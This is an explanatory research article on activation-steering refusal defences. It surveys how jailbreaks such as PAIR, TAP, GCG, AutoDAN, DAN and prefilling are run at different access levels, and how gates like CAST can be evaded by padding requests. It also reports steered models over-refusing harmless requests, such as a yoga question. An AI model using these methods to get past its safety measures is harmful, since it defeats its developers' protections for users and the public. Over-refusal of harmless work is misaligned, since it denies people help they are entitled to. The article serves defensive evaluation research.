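# How well activation-steering refusal defences withstand black-box and gray-box jailbreaks

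## What is a steering-based refusal defence, and what is it meant to stop?

A steering-based refusal defence changes some of a chat model's activations, the numbers it computes between question and answer, so that the model refuses harmful requests. This is an example of activation steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs to alter its behaviour without retraining it. The defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and does not filter its input or output. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a safety-trained model answer requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak may wrap the request in a story, translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, or append a string of odd characters found by a search program.

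### How a request becomes a refusal

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers usually a few thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP works on each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and leaving out some normalisation steps:

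$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats. Steering depends on each layer adding to the vector rather than replacing it, so that anything an operator adds at a middle layer carries through to the later ones.

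A chat model also wraps each user message in a template, and the few template tokens that follow the message affect how often the model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent the same harmful requests with and without those tokens. Removing them lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Llama-2-7B's from 100% to 85.3%. Much of the refusal seems to form only at these tokens, after the request ends and before the answer begins.

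Models learn to refuse during safety training, in which developers show them harmful prompts paired with refusals. These refusals tend to open the same way ("I'm sorry"). In a case study of a one-billion-parameter model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the repeated openings to training updates that push activations in much the same direction whatever the topic of the request. It is less clear how much of this direction exists before safety training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal direction of a finished model, OLMo-3, with its nearest counterpart in the same model before post-training. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. This is above chance, but the earlier direction is only a weak precursor, and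 the comparison covers one model.

A jailbreak can interfere with this late signal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) appended one adversarial suffix (a string of characters that defeats refusal when it follows a request) to 128 harmful requests given to a small Qwen model. The refusal signal in the last token's activation dropped to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally write the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment used only one suffix and one model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

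Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness mainly in the activation at the last token of the user's message, and refusal mainly at the end of the chat template. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without erasing the harmfulness signal, so the model answered requests it still represented as harmful. In those cases, a defence could use the remaining harmfulness signal to restore refusal.

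### The refusal direction

To restore the signal one has to know where it lies. The usual method is plain subtraction. Collect the activations $D_r$ on requests the model refuses and $D_c$ on requests it answers, at the same layer and token position, and take the difference of the averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{h \in D_r} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{h \in D_c} h$$

The vector $r$ is the refusal direction, and the method is called difference-in-means. Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether they were harmful, not by whether the model refused them. Both ways of sorting give almost the same groups for a chat model that refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests and answers nearly all ordinary ones. They used 128 prompts of each kind, computed a candidate vector for every layer and every template position after the request, and kept the one that worked best on separate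 validation prompts.

They then intervened in two ways. Erasing the direction from every activation made models answer harmful requests they had been refusing. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma model replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The pattern held in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The erasing half is an attack, and it requires the weights. Defences grew out of the adding half:

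$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

Here $h$ is the activation before steering, $h'$ the activation after it, and $\lambda$ a number that sets the strength.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and that refused requests average (1, 4) and answered requests average (1, 0). Then $r$ = (1, 4) − (1, 0) = (0, 4). The first number is the same in both averages, so only the second contributes to $r$. Suppose a jailbroken request has the activation (1, 2), halfway between the averages, and that this is low enough for the model to comply. Steering with $\lambda = 1$ moves it to (1, 2) + (0, 4) = (1, 6), well past the average for refused requests. Steering with $\lambda = 0.5$ would move it exactly to that average, (1, 4).

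Strengths from different papers can't be compared directly. Some researchers first shrink $r$ to length 1, so they would need a strength of 4 instead of 1 to produce the same push in the toy case. Models also differ in the size of their activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a length-1 direction with a strength of 100 on Gemma-2-9B but 2.5 on Llama-3-8B.

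### One direction or several?

Later work has qualified the single-direction result. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found directions that are independent in the strict sense that erasing one barely changes how strongly the other shows up in the activations at any layer.

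Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, which ranged from moral objection to a terse statement of confusion.

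Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how many directions are needed to control refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, they steered two models with one, two, three and five directions at a time. One direction was enough to control refusals produced by safety training, and adding more helped little. Several quite different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general, such as declining a physics question because an instruction said to decline everything.

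These findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because erasing refusal and inducing it are different tasks, and inducing it is easier. On Gemma, Joad and colleagues found that erasing a direction from any one category undid at most 14.1% of the model's refusals of prompts it should refuse, while erasing a direction built from all 11 categories together undid 81.1%. A model with several routes to refusal keeps refusing when one is blocked, but steering along any one of them is enough to make it refuse. A defence can therefore use a single direction even though refusal involves several, at least in the small and mid-sized open models that these groups tested.

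### Why adding r to everything fails

The formula $h' = h + \lambda r$ adds $\lambda r$ whether or not the request is harmful. In the toy case, this moves a harmless request at (1, 0) to (1, 4), the average position of refused requests, so the model will refuse it too.

Real models behave the same way. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal direction to every input of three models and ran seven kinds of jailbreak against them. Steering raised the share of attacks the models withstood from between a fifth and a half to practically all. The researchers then tested the same models on safe questions from XSTest that look dangerous, and on school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

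| Model | Attacks that failed, steered | Safe XSTest questions answered, before → after | GSM8K problems solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 92.4% → 4.0% | 81% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 97.2% → 71.6% | 96% → 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 82.0% → 6.0% | 79% → 0% |

A perfect defence score is therefore easy to get, and uninformative without the other columns. Joad and colleagues found the same on a balanced set of 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model would be right on exactly half. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised refusal of harmful prompts to between 92% and 100%, and refusal of harmless prompts to between 93% and 100%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as without steering.

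Practical defences therefore need a gate, a component that uses an activation to determine whether, or how strongly, to steer. Some gates switch steering on past a threshold, while Sheng and colleagues' method reduces steering to nearly zero on harmless inputs. A gated defence can fail because the gate misses an attack, or because the steering is too weak even when the gate detects the attack.

### Measuring success and cost

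Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce harmful content, as decided by a stated judge. Defence success rate is one minus that. Both sound simpler than they are, because papers count attempts differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version, which counts requests and not single responses:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge marks at least one of up to } K \text{ responses to request } i \text{ as a success}\big]$$

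With $K = 1$, this is the share of attempts that succeed. With larger $K$, the rate rises even if the attack gets no better. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries. Repeating a harmful request can even work without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each, and half of the requests got at least one harmful answer according to their stricter judge.

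The choice of judge matters at least as much. The crudest judges search the response for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if they find none. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages, and it succeeded 96.0% of the time by that standard, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model scored it for useful harmful content. Of 50 responses they examined from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

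That second judge followed the rubric of the StrongReject score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, devised because they kept finding "successful" jailbreaks with vacuous answers. A language model reads the forbidden request and the response, marks whether the response is a refusal ($\text{refused}$ = 1 or 0), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. Rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them gives

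$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Refusals and empty rambling both score 0. A non-refusal with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the StrongReject rubric overstated it by 0.012. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also reports consistently good results for StrongReject on two datasets, though judges in general did worse on ambiguous answers that stop short of refusing. An average StrongReject score of 0.3 could mean that three responses in ten were fully harmful, or that all of them were mildly harmful. Researchers therefore have to set a threshold to get a success rate, and Nguyen and colleagues used 0.5.

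Steering a model too strongly can make it incoherent, and neither phrase matching nor a judge that looks for harmful content detects this failure. Phrase matching counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, while the judge counts it as a successful defence because it contains no harmful content.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, covers part of that gap. The standard test, included in the table above, is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe counterparts. Ordinary safety training can already go too far by this measure. Llama-2-70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. But XSTest can also miss damage. The steered Qwen model still answered 71.6% of the safe questions,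 yet it solved only 1% of the mathematics problems.

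## What can an attacker see and control at each level of access?

An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's access to the model, and researchers usually classify attackers by that access. A black-box attacker can send inputs and read the replies, as any user of a chat service can. A gray-box attacker also has some extra access, such as the model's token probabilities or control over decoding settings like temperature (how randomly the model picks its next token), but doesn't have the weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and can therefore compute every activation and gradient. They can use the gradients to work out how a small change to the input would change the output.

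Some attackers have less than black-box access because they never see a reply. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this the no-box setting. The attacker writes the prompt beforehand and learns nothing from sending it that could improve the next one.

An attacker who runs their own copy of the weights doesn't need a jailbreak prompt, because they can leave the steering out or erase the refusal direction. A deployed steering defence therefore mostly has to stop attackers with less than white-box access. White-box prompt attacks on steered models are still worth running to estimate the worst case if the model and its steering vectors both leaked.

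### Where researchers draw the lines

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) both use "gray-box" much as above, for access to token probabilities and decoding controls. Other papers classify access differently, and they differ mostly over the probabilities. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) has no gray-box level and splits black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's output scores or only the generated text. *TASO* (2025) also counts probabilities as black-box, noting that OpenAI's interface supplied them for up to 20 tokens. *SelfGrader* (2026) counts logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, as white-box. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025)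 has only two levels and counts even partial visibility of the internals as white-box.

A search guided by token probabilities counts as a black-box attack in *TASO*, a gray-box attack for Park and colleagues, and a white-box attack in *SelfGrader*. *DecipherGuard* (2025) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean knowledge of a system's documentation or of which model it runs. This knowledge may help an attacker plan, but it isn't feedback from the target.

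Papers also disagree about prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) call it a black-box attack because it goes through a public interface. But the interface has to let the caller write the start of the reply, and they chose their six target models partly for that reason. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not allow this. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) excludes prefilling from its threat model. Prefilling fits better under gray-box access because it needs a control that ordinary chat users lack.

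The labels also don't cover the attacker's other resources. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), the attacker sees only the target's final replies, which is black-box by any definition, but also reads the internal refusal signals of an unrelated open model and uses them to choose prompts for the target. "Black-box" can also describe access to the defence instead of the model. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses the term for an attacker who can query a jailbreak detector for its score. For a steering defence, the equivalent would be reading the gate's output, which an operator has little reason to reveal. *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, in which the attacker sees only the final outcome, with no classifier internals and no partial text from before the defence has decided.

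A list of the signals and controls the attacker had is more useful for comparing two results than a label such as "black-box" or "gray-box". *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) comes close to providing such a list. For each model attacked, it records whether the attacker had full access, token probabilities or only tokens.

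### How feedback shapes the attack

Most automated jailbreaks are searches. The program changes a prompt, checks whether the new version is better, and continues from the better one. For this it needs a score, and the attacker's access determines which scores it can compute. A common choice is the probability that the model's reply starts by agreeing to help, because a model that starts this way tends to continue. If $P$ is the prompt and $y^*$ an agreeing opening of $k$ tokens, the score is

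$$S(P) = \log p(y^* \mid P) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p\big(y^*_j \mid P,\, y^*_{1:j-1}\big)$$

A white-box attacker can compute $S(P)$ and its gradient. A gray-box attacker may be able to read some of the terms in $S(P)$. A black-box attacker can't see $S(P)$ and has to judge progress from the model's replies.

An attacker who gets no feedback can't use the model's responses to improve a prompt, so they need a design that works on many models and requests. They usually use a fixed template that wraps any request in the same text. With DAN, a template that spread among ChatGPT users, the attacker asks the model to play a character without restrictions. AIM, one of the seven attacks that Sheng and colleagues used, is another ready-made prompt. Success rates vary widely between models. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tested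 ten of the most popular templates from a public collection. The average success rate was 56% on Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, 20% on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2-7B.

Other fixed attacks disguise the request with a cipher, a code format or a translation. Without feedback, the attacker also can't tell whether the target understood the disguised request. Hong and colleagues ran the same black-box attacks on six hosted models and five smaller open ones. In 20.3% of cases on the open models, the plain request got a harmful answer but the rewritten one got a harmless answer. On the hosted models, this happened in 4.2% of cases. In some of these cases the rewritten request was too hard for the model to follow, so a defence tested on such attacks can look stronger than it is, particularly on a small model.

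An attacker can get more variety by having another language model rewrite the request than by using a template. ReNeLLM, for example, combines rewriting with an invented scenario. In tests by Li and colleagues, a model judge counted it as successful on 81.5% of requests to DeepSeek V3 and 37.7% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rewriting model doesn't need to see the target's replies, but the better-known methods feed them back to it.

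PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced, is the standard example. One language model writes a candidate prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model gets the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new candidate. By default, PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each, so it relies more on trying many openings than on long refinement. It succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, 48% to GPT-4, 4% to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2.1. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. Each request allowed up to 90 tries, so $K$ in the formula for attack success rate is 90.

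*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which extends PAIR. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations of a prompt instead of one, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them. The target answers the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and about 38 queries for the best earlier method. Writing several variations mattered most for success. With only one per round, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Discarding unpromising variations mainly reduced the number of queries.

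PAIR and TAP need only text from the target, so they can run unchanged against a steered model. A refusal caused by steering looks like any other refusal. The attacker in *Steering Externalities* (2026) has this level of access and can adapt to the model's replies but can't see or alter the steering, which stays fixed throughout the attack.

Replies give an attacker only coarse feedback, though. Suppose rewording a prompt raises the probability of an agreeing first token from 0.1% to 1%. A model that always picks the most likely token will probably refuse both times, so a black-box attacker sees no progress. An attacker who can read the probabilities sees a tenfold improvement and knows which version to keep.

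Probability-guided search uses this. Andriushchenko and colleagues put a handwritten template around the request, add a suffix, change parts of the suffix at random, and keep a change if it makes an agreeing first token more likely. The search therefore optimises the $j = 1$ term of $S(P)$ without gradients. With some model-specific changes, this approach had a 100% success rate on 50 requests to GPT-4o and to several Llama models, as judged by GPT-4. (GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all 50 with the template alone.) The method works only where the interface returns probabilities. Anthropic's did not, so for Claude models they used prefilling or reused prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo. Two earlier attacks relied on an OpenAI setting that let callers shift token probabilities, and both stopped working when OpenAI changed the setting's behaviour. An operator can therefore choose, to some extent,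 which level of access attackers get.

AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) scores each prompt by the probability of the whole agreeing opening, instead of its first token. It starts with handwritten jailbreaks and has a language model produce variations. It then repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring prompts, swaps sentences and words between them, and makes small random changes. The resulting prompts are readable, so they can get past filters that flag improbable strings of characters. AutoDAN doesn't use gradients, but Tan and colleagues and Park and colleagues both list it as white-box. In principle, an attacker could run it against a service that returned the probability of any text the caller supplied. A list of the 20 most likely next tokens might not include the ones AutoDAN has to score.

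GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) does need gradients. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use them to shortlist replacement tokens for a suffix, then test a batch of replacements, keep the best one and repeat. The suffixes usually look like gibberish. When they optimised a suffix for many requests and several open models at once, it also worked on models they could only query, up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. Such transfer is unreliable. GCG suffixes that Chao and colleagues made on Vicuna worked on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of those to a later version of GPT-4.

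More access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. On Vicuna, where both methods could run directly, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 56%, although GCG used about 256,000 queries per request. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text itself. A white-box attacker can also run PAIR, so in principle white-box access sets the upper bound on attack strength. But GCG's failure against a steered model doesn't show that PAIR would fail too.

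### Knowing the defence

Careful papers specify an attacker's access to the model separately from their knowledge of its defence, because an attacker can have full access to the model and know nothing about the defence, or be limited to the chat window and know exactly how the defence works. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences that detect jailbreaks from activations, gives its attacker the model's weights and gradients, and separately lists what the attacker has from the defence, including its stored directions and detection thresholds.

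*CounterSteer* (2026) varies these more systematically. Its set-up carries over to jailbreaks, but its results don't directly, because it describes a steering defence against prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. The attacker always knows the published method, including the steered layers and the nominal strength. The weakest attacker only tries different wordings on the defended model and reads the output. A stronger attacker rebuilds the defence on the public weights and optimises suffixes on this copy. The strongest has the actual steering vector and optimises directly through the defended model.

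An attacker could realistically rebuild a steering defence. If an operator steers a public model, the attacker can download everything except the steering. The usual method for finding the refusal direction is also public and needs little data. An operator could keep the exact vector, layer and threshold secret, but an attacker who knows the method can probably make something close. More generally, security researchers assume that the attacker knows the design because, as Nasr and colleagues explain, the test result then reflects the strength of the defence and not the attacker's ignorance.

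The table combines the two questions. Each row describes the attacker's access to the defended model during the attack, regardless of which model they used to prepare the attack, so GCG and AutoDAN appear in two rows.

| Access to the defended model | Attack not designed around the defence | Attack designed around the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | DAN, AIM; GCG suffixes and AutoDAN prompts made earlier on an undefended model | Suffixes optimised on a rebuilt copy of the defence |
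| Black-box | PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM | Search for wordings by an attacker who knows the method, as in *CounterSteer* |
| Gray-box | Probability-guided search, prefilling | Search guided by a detector's score |
| White-box | GCG or AutoDAN run on the defended model with the usual score | Gradient search using the exact steering vector or thresholds, as in *CounterSteer* and *Revisiting JBShield* |

### Static and adaptive attacks

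A static attack is a jailbreak prepared in advance and replayed unchanged against the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker refines the jailbreak against that model. Static attacks therefore belong in the top row of the table, whatever method produced them.

Some researchers use "adaptive" more narrowly. Andriushchenko and colleagues reserve it for attacks designed for a particular target. PAIR run live against a steered model is adaptive in the broader sense because it revises its prompts in response to the model's refusals, but it isn't adaptive in the narrower sense unless someone modifies it for steering. Nasr and colleagues don't think attacks that are adaptive only in the broader sense test a defence well enough. They criticise defence papers for running generic attacks such as GCG and TAP on small budgets, without adjusting them to the defence. When they adjusted and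 scaled up their own attacks, they broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%.

GCG and AutoDAN need white-box access to produce a prompt, but papers on defences often use their prompts as static attacks. The number of queries is probably a large part of the reason. A new GCG run takes 256,000 queries per request, or 25.6 million for 100 requests. Sheng and colleagues compared six defences on three models, and attacking all 18 combinations this way would take about 460 million. Replaying a finished prompt takes one query. Replay also lets researchers give every defence exactly the same prompts. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), for example, runs a set of 1,500 GCG prompts for each model before and after applying a mitigation.

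PAIR can also be used as a static attack. Park and colleagues generated prompts with PAIR, AutoDAN and a probability-guided search against a model in its default state, then replayed those prompts after changing the system prompt. Readers therefore can't tell from an attack's name whether a test was adaptive, and need to check whether the search ran on the defended model.

A static test shows whether the defence stops jailbreaks already in circulation. According to *DecipherGuard*, attackers often take prompts from open-source repositories and community forums. A defence is useful if it stops those prompts without refusing ordinary requests. If it can't stop them, it is unlikely to do better against an attacker who keeps trying.

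But the result can overstate how well the defence works, partly because many of the prompts may fail even without it. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, GCG prompts failed 75% of the time on undefended Gemma-2-9B and 58% of the time on undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Raising Gemma's figure to 100% is therefore a gain on only a quarter of the prompts. The 1,500-prompt set is less affected by this problem because 60% of its prompts worked on the undefended model. Another 20% failed and 20% were borderline, so testers can also check whether the mitigation made any failed prompts succeed.

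A prompt tuned to one exact set-up can also stop working for reasons unrelated to safety. Park and colleagues swapped in system prompts that only gave the model a personality, such as being conscientious or extraverted. One of them cut the success rate of the replayed AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%, a drop that would look like an excellent defence in a steering paper. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of prompts from the probability-guided search instead rose from 2% to 58%. Steering changes the set-up too, so part of its success against static prompts may come from disrupting them rather than from recognising harm. Replaying the same prompts with a random vector of the same length in place of the refusal direction could test this.

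The largest gap is that nobody searched for prompts that work on the defended model. A GCG suffix has a high $S(P)$ on the model that produced it, but steering changes those probabilities, so the suffix may now score badly while others score well. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports an example in a Llama model that was trained, not steered, to resist injected instructions. Ordinary GCG suffixes never worked on it, but suffixes optimised on a related model with a similar defence worked 63.9% of the time, even though the attacker had only black-box access to the target. Suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked. The static score of zero was accurate for the ordinary suffixes tested, but it did not rule out that a search on a closer model would find better ones.

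## How do steering defences decide when to act, and how strongly?

Steering defences all add some vector to an activation:

$$h' = h + s(h)$$

Steering defences differ in how the added vector $s(h)$ depends on the activation $h$. The vector can be the same for every input, switch on past a threshold, vary in size with some measurement of $h$, or change direction with $h$. This choice determines how an attacker can get past the defence. If the vector is constant, a jailbreak has to move the activation so far from refusal that adding the vector can't bring it back. If the vector depends on $h$, the jailbreak can instead move the activation to where the vector is small.

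### Vectors that ignore the input

The simplest push is the refusal direction itself, $s(h) = \lambda r$, which can be somewhat selective if $\lambda$ is small. Suppose the toy model from earlier refuses once the second number of an activation reaches 3. A push of (0, 2) moves a jailbroken request from (1, 2) to (1, 4), so the model refuses it, and moves a harmless request from (1, 0) to (1, 2), so the model still answers it. But if a jailbreak leaves the request at (1, 0.5), the same push moves it only to (1, 2.5), and the model answers it.

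Some methods keep the constant push and look for a better vector, which Sheng and colleagues call vector calibration. Their examples include two methods from 2024, Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote. Surgical began as a remedy for over-refusal. As Sheng and colleagues describe it, the method computes a false-refusal direction $f$ by difference-in-means, then removes the part of $f$ that lies along the true refusal direction:

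$$f_\perp = f - \frac{f \cdot r}{r \cdot r}\, r$$

If $f$ = (2, 3) and $r$ = (0, 4), the fraction is 12/16, so $f_\perp$ = (2, 3) − (12/16)(0, 4) = (2, 0). Steering against $f_\perp$ should reduce false refusals without directly weakening real ones.

Jailbreak Antidote finds its direction $d$ with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It then keeps only some of the entries of $d$ and sets the rest to zero:

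$$s(h) = \lambda\,(m \odot d)$$

Here $m$ is a list of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Changing fewer entries should disturb the model's other computations less. Neither method has a gate, so both also move the activations of harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues plotted activations before and after steering with Surgical, and those of harmless prompts shifted considerably.

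CC-Delta, a more recent method, also applies a constant push, though it looks more selective. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) built it on a sparse autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero, and can approximately rebuild the activation from that list. The smallest autoencoder they used has about 65,000 features.

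To find the features that jailbreaks change, the researchers compare a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak template. They use only the request's tokens, which appear in both versions, so that the template's wording doesn't swamp the comparison. For each pair, they average every feature over those tokens and subtract the jailbroken average from the plain one. They discard features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect formatting. They then use a statistical test to select the features that shift consistently in one direction, and rank these by the size of the median shift relative to its spread. In their experiments, good protection often required steering tens to hundreds of features.

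If $z$ is the feature list of the current activation, $\Delta_z$ the average shift and $m$ a mask that selects the top features, steering changes $z$ to $z + \alpha(m \odot \Delta_z)$. The autoencoder converts this back with a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$, and the method adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct:

$$h' = \underbrace{W\big(z + \alpha (m \odot \Delta_z)\big) + b}_{\text{rebuilt after the shift}} + \underbrace{h - (Wz + b)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} = h + \alpha W (m \odot \Delta_z)$$

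The current features $z$ cancel out, leaving the same vector for every input. Assogba and colleagues derive this and confirm it numerically on four models. An operator can therefore compute the vector once and deploy the system without the autoencoder, which would otherwise make the steering step 13 to 29 times slower. The autoencoder still matters for choosing the vector, because stronger steering no longer made the model safer when the researchers compared the same tokens without it.

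Unlike $r$, CC-Delta's vector runs from the jailbroken version of a request back towards the plain one. It is meant to undo the disguise and leave the refusal to the model's safety training. It can therefore fail on a jailbreak that works through features other than those its training templates shifted, or on a harmful request that the model would answer even in plain wording.

### A similarity threshold

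*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which uses one vector to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering. The condition vector $c$ is for the gate, and the behaviour vector $v$ is the push. With $h_c$ for the activation at the layer where the gate reads:

$$s(h) = \begin{cases} \lambda v & \text{if } \cos(h_c, c) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

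The operator has to choose the layer, the threshold $\theta$ and which way the inequality points, and the method is highly sensitive to these choices. The re-implementation in *PatchBench* (2026) computes $c$ by applying PCA to pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, then uses a validation set to test different layers, both directions of the inequality, and thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used CAST as a comparison for their own method. They chose the gate's layer from the first 15 and checked the condition only while the model processed the prompt. Their results on plain harmful requests about crime, without jailbreaks, show the gate working and failing in both directions:

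| Model | Harmful requests refused, no gate → CAST | Harmless requests refused, no gate → CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% → 81.8% | 25.0% → 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.4% → 65.4% | 48.6% → 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.2% → 41.2% | 47.2% → 0.6% |

On the 8B model, the gate removed nearly all the over-refusal with little downside. On the 1B model, the results were identical to those of steering without a gate, as if the gate had triggered steering on every prompt. On the 3B model, the gate evidently missed many harmful requests. Sheng and colleagues found that harmless prompts could also trigger steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, most mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, and the model solved none of them.

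To switch CAST off, an attacker has to move the cosine similarity across the threshold. Because cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, the attacker can do this without removing the harmful signal. In the toy case, let $c$ = (0, 1) and $\theta$ = 0.5. The request at (1, 2) has a similarity of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89, and gets the full push. If a long, innocuous story around the request moves it to (4, 2), the harmful component stays at 2, but the similarity drops to $2/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.45, and CAST no longer applies the push. Real activations are more complicated, so whether padding has this effect depends on the model and on $c$.

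CAST can also fail after the gate has fired. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that flaws in the behaviour vector may make refusals inconsistent.

### A strength that depends on the input

CAST applies the same strength to every request that sets it off, although some jailbreaks need a stronger push than others. In the toy model, a request whose second number is $y$ needs $y + 4\lambda$ to reach 3, so the smallest strength that works is

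$$\lambda = \frac{3 - y}{4}$$

The strength of the push a request needs increases linearly with its distance from refusal. A request at (1, 2) needs a strength of 0.25, and one at (1, 1) needs 0.5.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found a nearly linear relation of this kind in three real models. They took harmful requests that a model answered, steered each with increasing strength until the model refused, and recorded the strength together with the request's starting position. They measure position along a rejection direction $d_R$, the average activation of refused harmful requests minus the average $\mu$ of answered harmful requests:

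$$\text{pos}_R = (h - \mu) \cdot d_R, \qquad \lambda_r = w_r\,\text{pos}_R + b_r$$

They fit $w_r$ and $b_r$ to the recorded pairs and then adjust them with a search on validation data. (The paper calls the fit logistic regression, but the formula is a straight line.)

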